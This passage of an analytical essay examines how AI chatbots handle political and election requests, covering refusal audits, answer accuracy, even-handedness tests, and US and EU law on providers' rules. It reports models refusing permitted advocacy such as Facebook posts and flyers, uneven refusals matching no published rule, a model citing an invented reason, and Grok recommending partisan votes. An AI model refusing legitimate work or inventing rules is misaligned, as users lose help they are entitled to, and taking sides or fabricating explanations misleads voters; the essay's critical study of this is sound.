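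| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not reported |

Google and Anthropic roughly doubled their acceptance rates. OpenAI started higher and improved less. The researchers used more prompts the second time, which could explain some of the change, but a gain as large as Google's is hard to explain that way.

All the remaining refusals by Western models were of requests for Facebook posts. Claude explained every disputed position when asked for the arguments, but declined to write 42% of the posts. A post may contain much the same information as a list of arguments, so advocacy seems to prompt the refusals rather than the subject. The Oversight Board found a similar pattern six months later: most models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks. This pattern is unhelpful to the council candidate, because a campaign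 mostly needs posts and flyers and can usually work out its own arguments.

Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent each prompt only once, in English, and didn't follow up. They counted an answer as accepted even if it did the task and then added counterarguments. The Oversight Board defined compliance more strictly and asked for different things, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. Every provider in the two tests that also appears in later audits had a newer model by mid-2026, which is another reason to trust the patterns more than the exact rates.

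### Google's block on election questions

Google went further than refusing advocacy. In December 2023, it announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) and AI search feature would answer before the 2024 US presidential election.

There was a decent case for blocking election questions. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* describes a 2024 workshop whose participants rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate and 40% as harmful. Asked where to vote in one Philadelphia ZIP code, Gemini replied that no voting precinct with that code existed. A model that makes such mistakes probably does less damage if it sends people elsewhere. But blocking a whole subject also stops the correct answers, even for people who only want to know what a primary is.

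Google loosened the block at different times in different products, and its general usage policy doesn't mention the block. The briefing paper *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* cites reports that Gemini was far less willing than other models to discuss political figures and elections. By June 2026, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave complete and accurate answers to 84% of voters' questions in an audit conducted through Google's programming interface. The Gemini app may still have had restrictions that the interface lacked.

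For a time, Google's AI search feature answered election questions with lists of links instead of written summaries. The change began around February 2, 2026, while States United, a US group that works on elections, was conducting its study *AI and Elections* (2026). The summaries came back on some days, and spot checks on other subjects still produced them. The summaries had mentioned the state's official election website 55.6% of the time. The new format had no text in which to mention it, but it provided more links, 9.6 on average instead of 3.7.

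States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and one reason it gave was to make AI search "more monetizable". The group treats this as an admission of a commercial motive, but I don't think it's good evidence of one. A model has no special knowledge of its developer's business decisions, and the invented rules in the Oversight Board's study show how easily a model can produce a plausible reason. Google could instead have wanted fewer wrong answers about elections.

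### Are the answers about voting correct?

In autumn 2025, States United also found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses from the two services to questions about registration, dates, polling places, postal voting and candidates in three states.

ChatGPT still left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, partly because Arizona had at least nine candidates and filing hadn't closed. The omissions probably hurt little-known candidates most. Our council candidate could follow every rule in OpenAI's policy and still be left out when a voter asks ChatGPT who is on the ballot.

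The most thorough audit before the midterms, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), found more problems. The researchers, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected 2,400 responses from six models in June 2026. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official sources. In English, 71% of these answers were accurate and complete, 16% were essentially correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

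GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Every model did worse in Spanish, where the overall figure fell to 55%, though no provider has a written rule that calls for poorer service to Spanish-speaking voters.

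The leading questions contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting by noncitizens or tampering with voting machines. All six models rejected these claims at high rates in English, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The models seem to be better at rejecting conspiracy theories than at correctly stating practical details, such as which documents a voter in Georgia has to bring.

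A third test gives a much worse impression. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

The error rates of 0%, 12% and 36% don't necessarily conflict. States United asked standard questions in three states. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing rules, lawsuits or past controversies, and counted outdated answers as well as wrong ones. Forum AI's questions came from a study of news in general, where there may be no official page to copy the answer from. A voter who asks when the polls open in a state with stable rules can probably rely on the answer, but I'd be more careful with a question about a recently changed law.

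These errors mostly aren't breaches of a usage policy, because usage policies govern users. A model can also score well on Anthropic's own election test and still make them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to nearly every request on that test, but only 64% of its English answers in the June audit were accurate and complete. The results can differ because a model can help with a legitimate question without answering it fully. The audit also used Claude's programming interface, so its results don't reflect the banner in the Claude app that refers users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service.

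### Voting advice and Grok's endorsements

On the day of the November 2025 elections, users of X posted screenshots in which Grok recommended every Democrat when asked how to fill in a sample Virginia ballot. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) adds that Grok advised the article's writer to support a redistricting measure backed by California's Democratic governor. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, clearly disliked the advice. A few screenshots can't show how often Grok made such recommendations, or whether it would have recommended Republicans to a user who had described different views.

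The Oversight Board's data make the reports more believable, at least as a sign that Grok will take a position. Overall, Grok 4 Fast almost never declined to give a political opinion. It gave clear answers less often on American politics, with a yes or no to only 31 of about 60 questions, and 3% of those answers favoured the US authorities in question. The Board suggests that some models may default to unfavourable answers, so the low share doesn't prove hostility to the government of the day.

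xAI's usage policy has no election clause, so an endorsement by Grok doesn't contradict it. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, reports that X nevertheless changed the chatbot after five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most US states, warned that it was spreading election misinformation.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally draw on a verified database of candidates' positions instead of the whole internet. He didn't dismiss existing chatbots, because most voters won't spend hours on research and the tools are getting more accurate. But he thought the chatbots probably favour more vocal candidates, a bias that can arise without anyone intending it.

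### How the companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models treat political views equally. Anthropic's method, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are for the same kind of help but are written from opposite political sides.

Suppose one user asks for a short essay arguing that the Democratic approach to health care is better than the Republican one, and another asks for the same essay with the parties swapped. The model writes four paragraphs with evidence for the first user and two paragraphs for the second, one of which lists objections. Neither answer contains a false statement, and each might look fine alone, but a language model that compares them for depth, evidence and willingness to help would grade the pair as uneven. The grader separately records whether the answers acknowledge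 opposing views and whether they refuse the request.

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each in five wordings from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

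Both companies therefore treat refusals as a problem. That is sound if the model refuses one side more than the other, but equal refusals aren't biased in the usual sense. Suppose two models each receive 100 pairs of requests, with one conservative and one liberal request in each pair. The first model refuses both requests in 50 pairs, while the second refuses every conservative request and no liberal one. Each refuses 100 of 200 requests, but only the second treats the two sides differently. A fair test therefore has to report refusals for each side as well as the total.

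The total still matters because a model that declines all political writing can't help anyone who wants it. I'd count that as a failure of usefulness, and possibly of free expression, but not as bias.

The Oversight Board and OpenAI also have conflicting standards for a good answer. When the Oversight Board asked models whether a user should support a government, it recorded a balanced reply as a refusal. OpenAI would mark down a plain "yes" as the model's own political opinion. A developer can't satisfy both measures, and a low refusal rate on such questions may just mean that the model readily endorses people.

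Pairs drawn from American politics miss some kinds of unevenness. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still write a flyer against Trump but not against Xi. The companies' scores may also depend on who is asking. In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and found the models "sensitive to steering" (Kulp 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). Another MIT group, now studying the answers that voters get, told Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but that voters shouldn't treat AI as a neutral source.

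Even-handedness is separate from compliance with a usage policy. A model that wrote 5,000 personalised emails for each party's candidate would be even-handed, but it would also help both campaigns break OpenAI's rules.

### How far refusals track the written policy

Anthropic offers the best comparison, because it archives its old policies and outsiders tested its models under three of them.

| Test | Anthropic's written rule at the time | Result |
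|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Political advocacy barred for businesses but not for individuals | Claude refused every Facebook post |
| August–September 2025 | Nobody may advocate a party, issue or position | Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58% of the Facebook posts |
| March 2026 | Advocacy allowed unless deceptive or aimed at individual voters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of flyers and limericks about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones |

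Claude refused every post in 2024, when the policy let individuals argue for a cause, but wrote most of them in the summer of 2025, when the policy, read literally, forbade them all. If refusals followed the written rule, Claude should have been most reluctant in the summer of 2025. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts changed between tests, and some of the 2024 refusals may have come from Anthropic's rules on hate speech, since the prompts touched on race, religion and gender. Still, it's hard to find a reading of the policies that would predict these results.

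Models from the same company also behave differently under the same policy. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests for criticism of restrictive governments and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, though Google's usage policy applies equally to both. Claude Opus 4.1 refused nearly half of the requests about permissive places other than Taiwan, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 7.5%. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, when its broad ban on advocacy was still in force, and Sonnet 4.5 two weeks after the ban ended. Opus's training may have reflected the old rule, in which case a model can keep refusing requests after the policy changes, but two models are too few to establish this.

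The models' answers match the written rules more closely at the permissive and restrictive extremes. xAI has few written restrictions on political content, and Grok accepted every request from The Future of Free Speech. DeepSeek bans content that subverts state power, and its model refused to discuss subjects that the Chinese government suppresses. But DeepSeek-V3 also refused a request for a flyer against the Saudi government, citing Saudi law. A Chinese company's rule on subversion doesn't obviously require that refusal.

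Outside researchers have done little to test OpenAI's central political rule. GPT-5 declined about a third of the Facebook posts in 2025, but a single post about colonialism isn't scaled campaign messaging, so those refusals are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT would stop a campaign from producing messages in bulk. To find out, researchers would have to send each model requests that its provider's policy clearly forbids and similar ones it allows, then count how often the model answers the first kind and refuses the second. Anthropic does this for its own models, with prompts it chose itself.

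Until someone independently checks the models' answers against the written rules, the council candidate shouldn't treat a refusal as proof that a rule exists, even if the model cites one. Getting all 5,000 emails out of ChatGPT doesn't mean that OpenAI permits them, either. The Oversight Board wants providers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure causes a refusal, which would at least let the candidate check the stated reason.

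## What can American law require of these rules?

The law is clear that if ChatGPT refuses to write a council candidate's campaign leaflet, the candidate can't use the First Amendment to make OpenAI write it. The law is much less clear when a government tells OpenAI to change its rules and the company claims a free speech right of its own.

### Why the candidate has no constitutional claim

The First Amendment restrains only government, a principle lawyers call the state action doctrine. A public library that lets residents use its printers couldn't turn the candidate away because the librarian disliked the leaflet's politics, but OpenAI could refuse for that reason without violating the Constitution.

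The Supreme Court listed the main exceptions in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private body counts as the government if it performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed, if the government compels it to act, or if it acts jointly with the government. Writing leaflets has never been a function that only governments perform, and OpenAI doesn't act jointly with the state merely because federal agencies buy its products. Compulsion is the most promising exception, but the candidate would have to show that an official forced OpenAI to refuse.

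A company's size doesn't change the result. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Prager University, a conservative media group, over YouTube's restrictions on its videos. The court did so even though YouTube invites the public to post there. Courts would probably treat a popular chatbot the same way.

Other laws give the candidate little help. The provider could answer a contract claim by citing its ban on campaigning. Federal law requires a broadcaster that gives one candidate airtime to offer rivals equal opportunities, but that duty doesn't extend to chatbots.

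### Does the company have a right to its rules?

If a state legislature required every chatbot to write leaflets for any candidate who asks, OpenAI would probably rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could moderate posts. Florida's law also restricted their power to ban candidates for office.

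The Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to correct what the state sees as ideological imbalance. It didn't finally decide whether the two laws were valid. *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024) explains that the Court sent the cases back so that lower courts could apply the proper test for challenges to a law as a whole.

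Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment also protects AI companies when they select training data, set alignment objectives (the behaviour they train a model towards) and shape guardrails. On this view, OpenAI's refusal to write a leaflet resembles a newspaper's refusal to print one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. A duty to write leaflets arguably goes further, because the company would have to compose the message as well as carry it.

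The argument against extending *Moody* to chatbots is that a model composes new text that nobody at the company has read, whereas a social network chooses among existing posts. The leaflet will also carry the candidate's name, and few voters would take it as a statement of OpenAI's views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, doubted in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide what is hateful. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* found similar doubts among almost all the justices, though it points out that the status of AI wasn't formally at issue.

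*Moody* also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms only give users what they seem to want. That question matters in Illinois's suit against TikTok, in which the state argues that the app's recommendations are designed only to keep people using it and therefore express nothing. JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's technology law journal, reports that the case survived TikTok's motion to dismiss.

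A written political rule probably helps a provider argue that its refusals are editorial judgments. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging looks much like editorial judgment because it is a content standard that people at the company chose and published. Unexplained refusals are harder to defend this way. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's uneven treatment of flyers against different leaders matched no published rule. A company that can't say why its model refused would have trouble persuading a judge that the refusal expressed the company's views.

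### *Garcia* and the speech status of outputs

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case unrelated to elections. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that its chatbot had caused his death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Courthouse News reports that she held the company's language models "are not speech", but it quotes her as writing only that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She faulted the company for comparing chatbots to other media without explaining why words strung together by a model are speech. The Free Speech Center at MTSU adds that she limited the point to "this stage" of the case. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed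 her reasoning.

Free speech groups objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. Their worry matters for political speech because, if chatbot text were an ordinary product, a state might try to forbid models from criticising the governor, much as it bans unsafe appliances.

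In the ruling, Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Barthold relies on this right as well as on editorial control. A ban on chatbots criticising the governor would infringe that right even if the model and its maker had no speech rights.

A right to receive speech doesn't protect a chatbot's refusal, since the user receives no speech when the chatbot refuses. If a state tried to abolish OpenAI's ban on campaign messages, OpenAI would need to defend the ban as an editorial choice, which is the argument courts have tested least on chatbots.

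### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

A government has more freedom to set rules for the AI it buys than for the AI everyone else uses. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. On December 11, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued instructions to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

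The order sets out two principles. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, truth-seeking means a model should give accurate, evidence-based answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not intentionally build in political judgments. A user can still explicitly ask for a partisan answer.

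MeriTalk reports that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the unbiased AI principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. Agencies must also give staff a way to report systems that don't meet the principles. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages them to comply (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025). The memo will lapse on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office renews it (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

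None of this requires OpenAI to change the chatbot that the council candidate uses. A vendor could sell agencies a separate version, as Anthropic has done for national security customers. OpenAI could probably keep its ban on campaign messages in the federal version, because a ban that applies to every party doesn't look like a partisan judgment.

In practice the conditions may be fairly weak. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. But a company that wants federal business may prefer to train one model that meets the conditions rather than maintain two, in which case all its users would get a model that follows the federal government's definition of neutrality.

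The Constitution limits the conditions the government can attach to its purchases. In a 2013 case about grants for fighting AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. So a contract could require a neutral model for the Department of Labor, but it probably couldn't require the vendor to make its public chatbot praise the president.

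### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test so far of the government's purchasing power involved a usage policy's limits on surveillance and weapons, rather than elections. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude under a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. That version still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

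In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military.

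Anthropic sued in two courts, under different statutes, and got opposite results. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's main argument that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the statute didn't authorise the designation and so didn't reach the free speech question.

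Both courts relied heavily on timing. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Department kept giving it work. The California court noted that the usage restrictions had also been in force for two years while officials praised the company. Then in February, Anthropic refused the new term and said so publicly. The refusal and the public statement were practically the same event, so the dates can't show which provoked the government.

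The California court had better evidence of motive because the Department's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The penalties were also broader and included an order that the Department's other suppliers stop dealing with Anthropic. A customer who dislikes a contract term can buy elsewhere but can't normally give such an order. The court treated it as an exercise of sovereign power, which judges defer to less than a purchasing decision.

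Although the courts reached different results, both held that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, and neither thought that the Department had to keep buying Claude. Neither decided whether the usage restrictions are themselves speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term is not speech, but says a different claim may be possible because language models are "in a sense built out of expression".

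For political rules, this means a state tourism office could stop using ChatGPT because OpenAI's ban on lobbying got in its way. But under the California court's reasoning, if OpenAI's chief executive defended the ban in a newspaper, the state couldn't respond by also forbidding its road builders to use ChatGPT.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

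### Persuasion, investigation and coercion

Officials often try to influence providers without buying anything or passing a law. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may criticise speech and urge companies to stop supporting it, but may not threaten to use government power against a company in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun-rights advocacy, and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations. The justices unanimously allowed the suit to proceed.

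Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. An election official who emails OpenAI to ask that ChatGPT correct false polling dates is persuading. If the email adds that the state will open a tax inquiry unless ChatGPT also stops criticising the governor, the official is coercing OpenAI.

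Letters from a single member of Congress are usually permitted. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to AI companies in March 2026, he could embarrass them or propose a bill, but he couldn't fine them.

Letters from state attorneys general are more threatening, because attorneys general can demand documents and sue. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might violate consumer protection law. That law can apply to a company that advertises its chatbot as neutral while secretly training it to favour one party, but it is poorly suited to an unflattering ranking of presidents, which is an opinion.

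An investigation can be unlawful retaliation. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because he had probably made it in retaliation for the group's reporting about X. An AI company could make a similar argument if an attorney general investigated it over its model's political answers, although it might first have to establish that those answers are speech.

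Pressure on a provider could also revive the council candidate's constitutional claim, since a refusal that an official coerced may count as state action. Proving coercion would be hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the harm. This would be even harder for a chatbot user, who can rarely tell why a request was refused, let alone whether the governor's office pressured the provider.

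### State laws on election deepfakes

Legislatures can regulate election fakes directly, but some of these laws have failed in court. California's AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing realistic fake audio or video that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting machines, allowed satire only with a disclaimer, and let anyone who received the material sue for damages.

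In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a challenge by three makers of political humour, including the satirical site The Babylon Bee. The law singled out speech by topic. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that flattered one, and it gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than everyone else. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Judge John Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but found that California could have done so while restricting speech less. He also found the law too vague.

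Montana's law had a similar weakness. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that the law required disclaimers on negative political ads containing AI-generated material. In September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing it against a former legislator, Dan Bartel, and the political committee whose ads he coordinates. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the judge thought they had good reason to fear prosecution because of complaints during the primary. The order protects only those ads, so other Montana campaigns can't assume they are safe.

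These rulings show how much more freedom companies have than legislatures. Anthropic can forbid misleading claims about candidates and let its own staff decide what counts as misleading. A statute with the same wording would probably fail for vagueness. OpenAI bans truthful campaign email if a machine wrote it in bulk. If Congress did the same, it would be restricting core political speech, and the ban would probably fail strict scrutiny. The federal bill on deceptive AI content that OpenAI supports could face some of the same objections as AB 2839.

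A legislature could copy the providers' bans on false voting information, such as false polling dates, with less legal risk than their rules on persuasion or insults. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

State AI laws also face opposition from the White House, which, GovCIO reports, wants a single national policy. On the day Vought issued the neutrality memo, Trump signed another order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

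### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Red Pilling of Politics*, 2025). So someone defamed in a Facebook post generally has to sue the author, not Meta.

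Another California law, AB 2655, also failed under Section 230. It required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, and Judge Mendez held that it conflicted with the federal statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent one of the challengers.

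Section 230 gives a company no immunity for information that it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing, and this probably includes text its own model writes. Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT about a council candidate, and it falsely answers that the candidate has a conviction for fraud. The voter supplied only a question, and OpenAI trained the model that composed the accusation, so OpenAI is probably at least partly responsible for it and has no immunity. The company would have a stronger claim to immunity if a user had pasted in the accusation and asked only for help with the spelling. Courts have hardly addressed either situation.

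Providers also risk weakening a Section 230 defense if they rely on *Moody*. Section 230 protects them only for information from somebody else, and a model's answers hardly fit that description if they are the company's own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used this reasoning to hold that Section 230 didn't protect the app's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. Other courts have continued to treat recommendations as protected.

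A provider without immunity can still win a defamation suit. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money, a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. But a provider has to defend such a suit, while a social network can often get one dismissed early. That gives providers a legal reason to make their models cautious about accusations against named politicians, whatever their usage policies say about campaigning.

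## What do EU rules require of AI providers?

Unlike the First Amendment, EU law can require a private company to consider users' freedom of expression when it enforces its own rules. Most of the relevant duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The DSA sets different duties for different kinds of online service, but it has no category for chatbots. If the council candidate were running in Cork, Ireland, their rights against OpenAI would depend first on which kind of service ChatGPT is.

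### Host, platform or search engine?

The DSA governs intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information. The basic kinds are "mere conduits" such as internet access providers, caching services that keep temporary copies, and hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. An online platform is a host that also spreads users' information to the public, as Facebook does. A search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format.

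The strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines. Peers (2026), a law professor, explains that the European Commission designates services that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month and then enforces the DSA against them. The threshold is currently 45 million users.

A chatbot without web access fits the DSA's categories badly. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a host because it stores prompts and conversations that users expect to find again. They respond to an earlier objection that the model, not the user, produces the text. That objection is right about the answers, but users do write the prompts. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the answers don't meet the definition of hosting, which matters because many of the DSA's protections cover only information that users provide.

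They also argue that a chatbot without web access could count as a search engine, because a model retrieves knowledge from its parameters much as a search engine retrieves it from an index. This seems too broad a reading, because the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from its training doesn't search any.

The case is much stronger when the chatbot can search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse point to an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, which describes how an online search engine might use a chatbot to search websites and combine the results into one answer. The legal scholar Joan Barata was more doubtful. In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he told Tech Policy Press that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that helping people search differs from delivering elaborate answers.

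The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on November 6, puts ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU at 159.1 million. The only other search engines on the list are Google Search and Bing. The Commission had not yet published the decision.

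The designation leaves the status of ordinary chat unclear. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* asks whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the whole service or only to its search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million are search users, only part of ChatGPT's audience. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If a voter in Cork asks ChatGPT which parties support a new bus route and it searches the web, the DSA's rules for search engines clearly apply. If a candidate asks for a speech and the model writes it without searching, the rules apply only if chat counts as a related system. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of queries that use search, so it may be unclear whether the rules cover more than half of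 queries.

A chatbot inside a social network is easier to classify. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). X has used Grok since 2024 to let people generate text and images and to add context to their posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). The Commission had already designated X as a very large platform, so it didn't need to designate Grok separately.

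Smaller chatbots are not in the top tier. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers for the six months to October 31, 2025 were "well below" the threshold. The Commission's list doesn't include Claude, DeepSeek or the standalone Gemini and Grok apps as separate services, although Google Search's designation covers the AI answers inside it.

The table shows how the DSA's main articles probably apply to three kinds of chatbot.

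| DSA duty | Chatbot below the threshold | ChatGPT | Grok inside X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms, applied with regard to rights (Article 14) | If it is an intermediary service | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for restrictions (Article 17) | If it is a host | If it is a host | Yes, for users' posts and accounts |
| Complaints and outside dispute settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | Only if it is also a platform | Perhaps for public custom chatbots | Yes, for users' posts and accounts |
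| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | No | From January 2027 | Yes |
| Researchers' access (Article 40) | No | From January 2027 | Yes |

### What a refused user can demand

Article 14 comes closest to giving the candidate a free speech claim against OpenAI. Companies must explain in clear, unambiguous language what restrictions they place on information that users provide, and tell users about significant changes. They must enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. The largest services must also summarize their terms briefly and publish them in the official languages of every member state where they operate.

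The candidate could argue that OpenAI's rule on campaigning fails the test of clarity because OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". OpenAI also overwrites the help-centre article that explains the rule, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to inform users of significant changes.

The duty on fundamental rights is harder to use. It covers how a company applies and enforces its restrictions, but how far it limits what the company may restrict is debatable. The candidate would have a better case against losing an account over one fundraising post than against the ban on bulk messages. OpenAI could defend the ban by arguing that it treats all parties alike and leaves the candidate free to write the emails some other way.

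Article 14 also works best for written rules. Barata pointed out that AI companies implement some of their content policies technically instead of formulating them as rules. For example, no published rule matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's uneven treatment of flyers, so a regulator could not have told Anthropic to clarify one.

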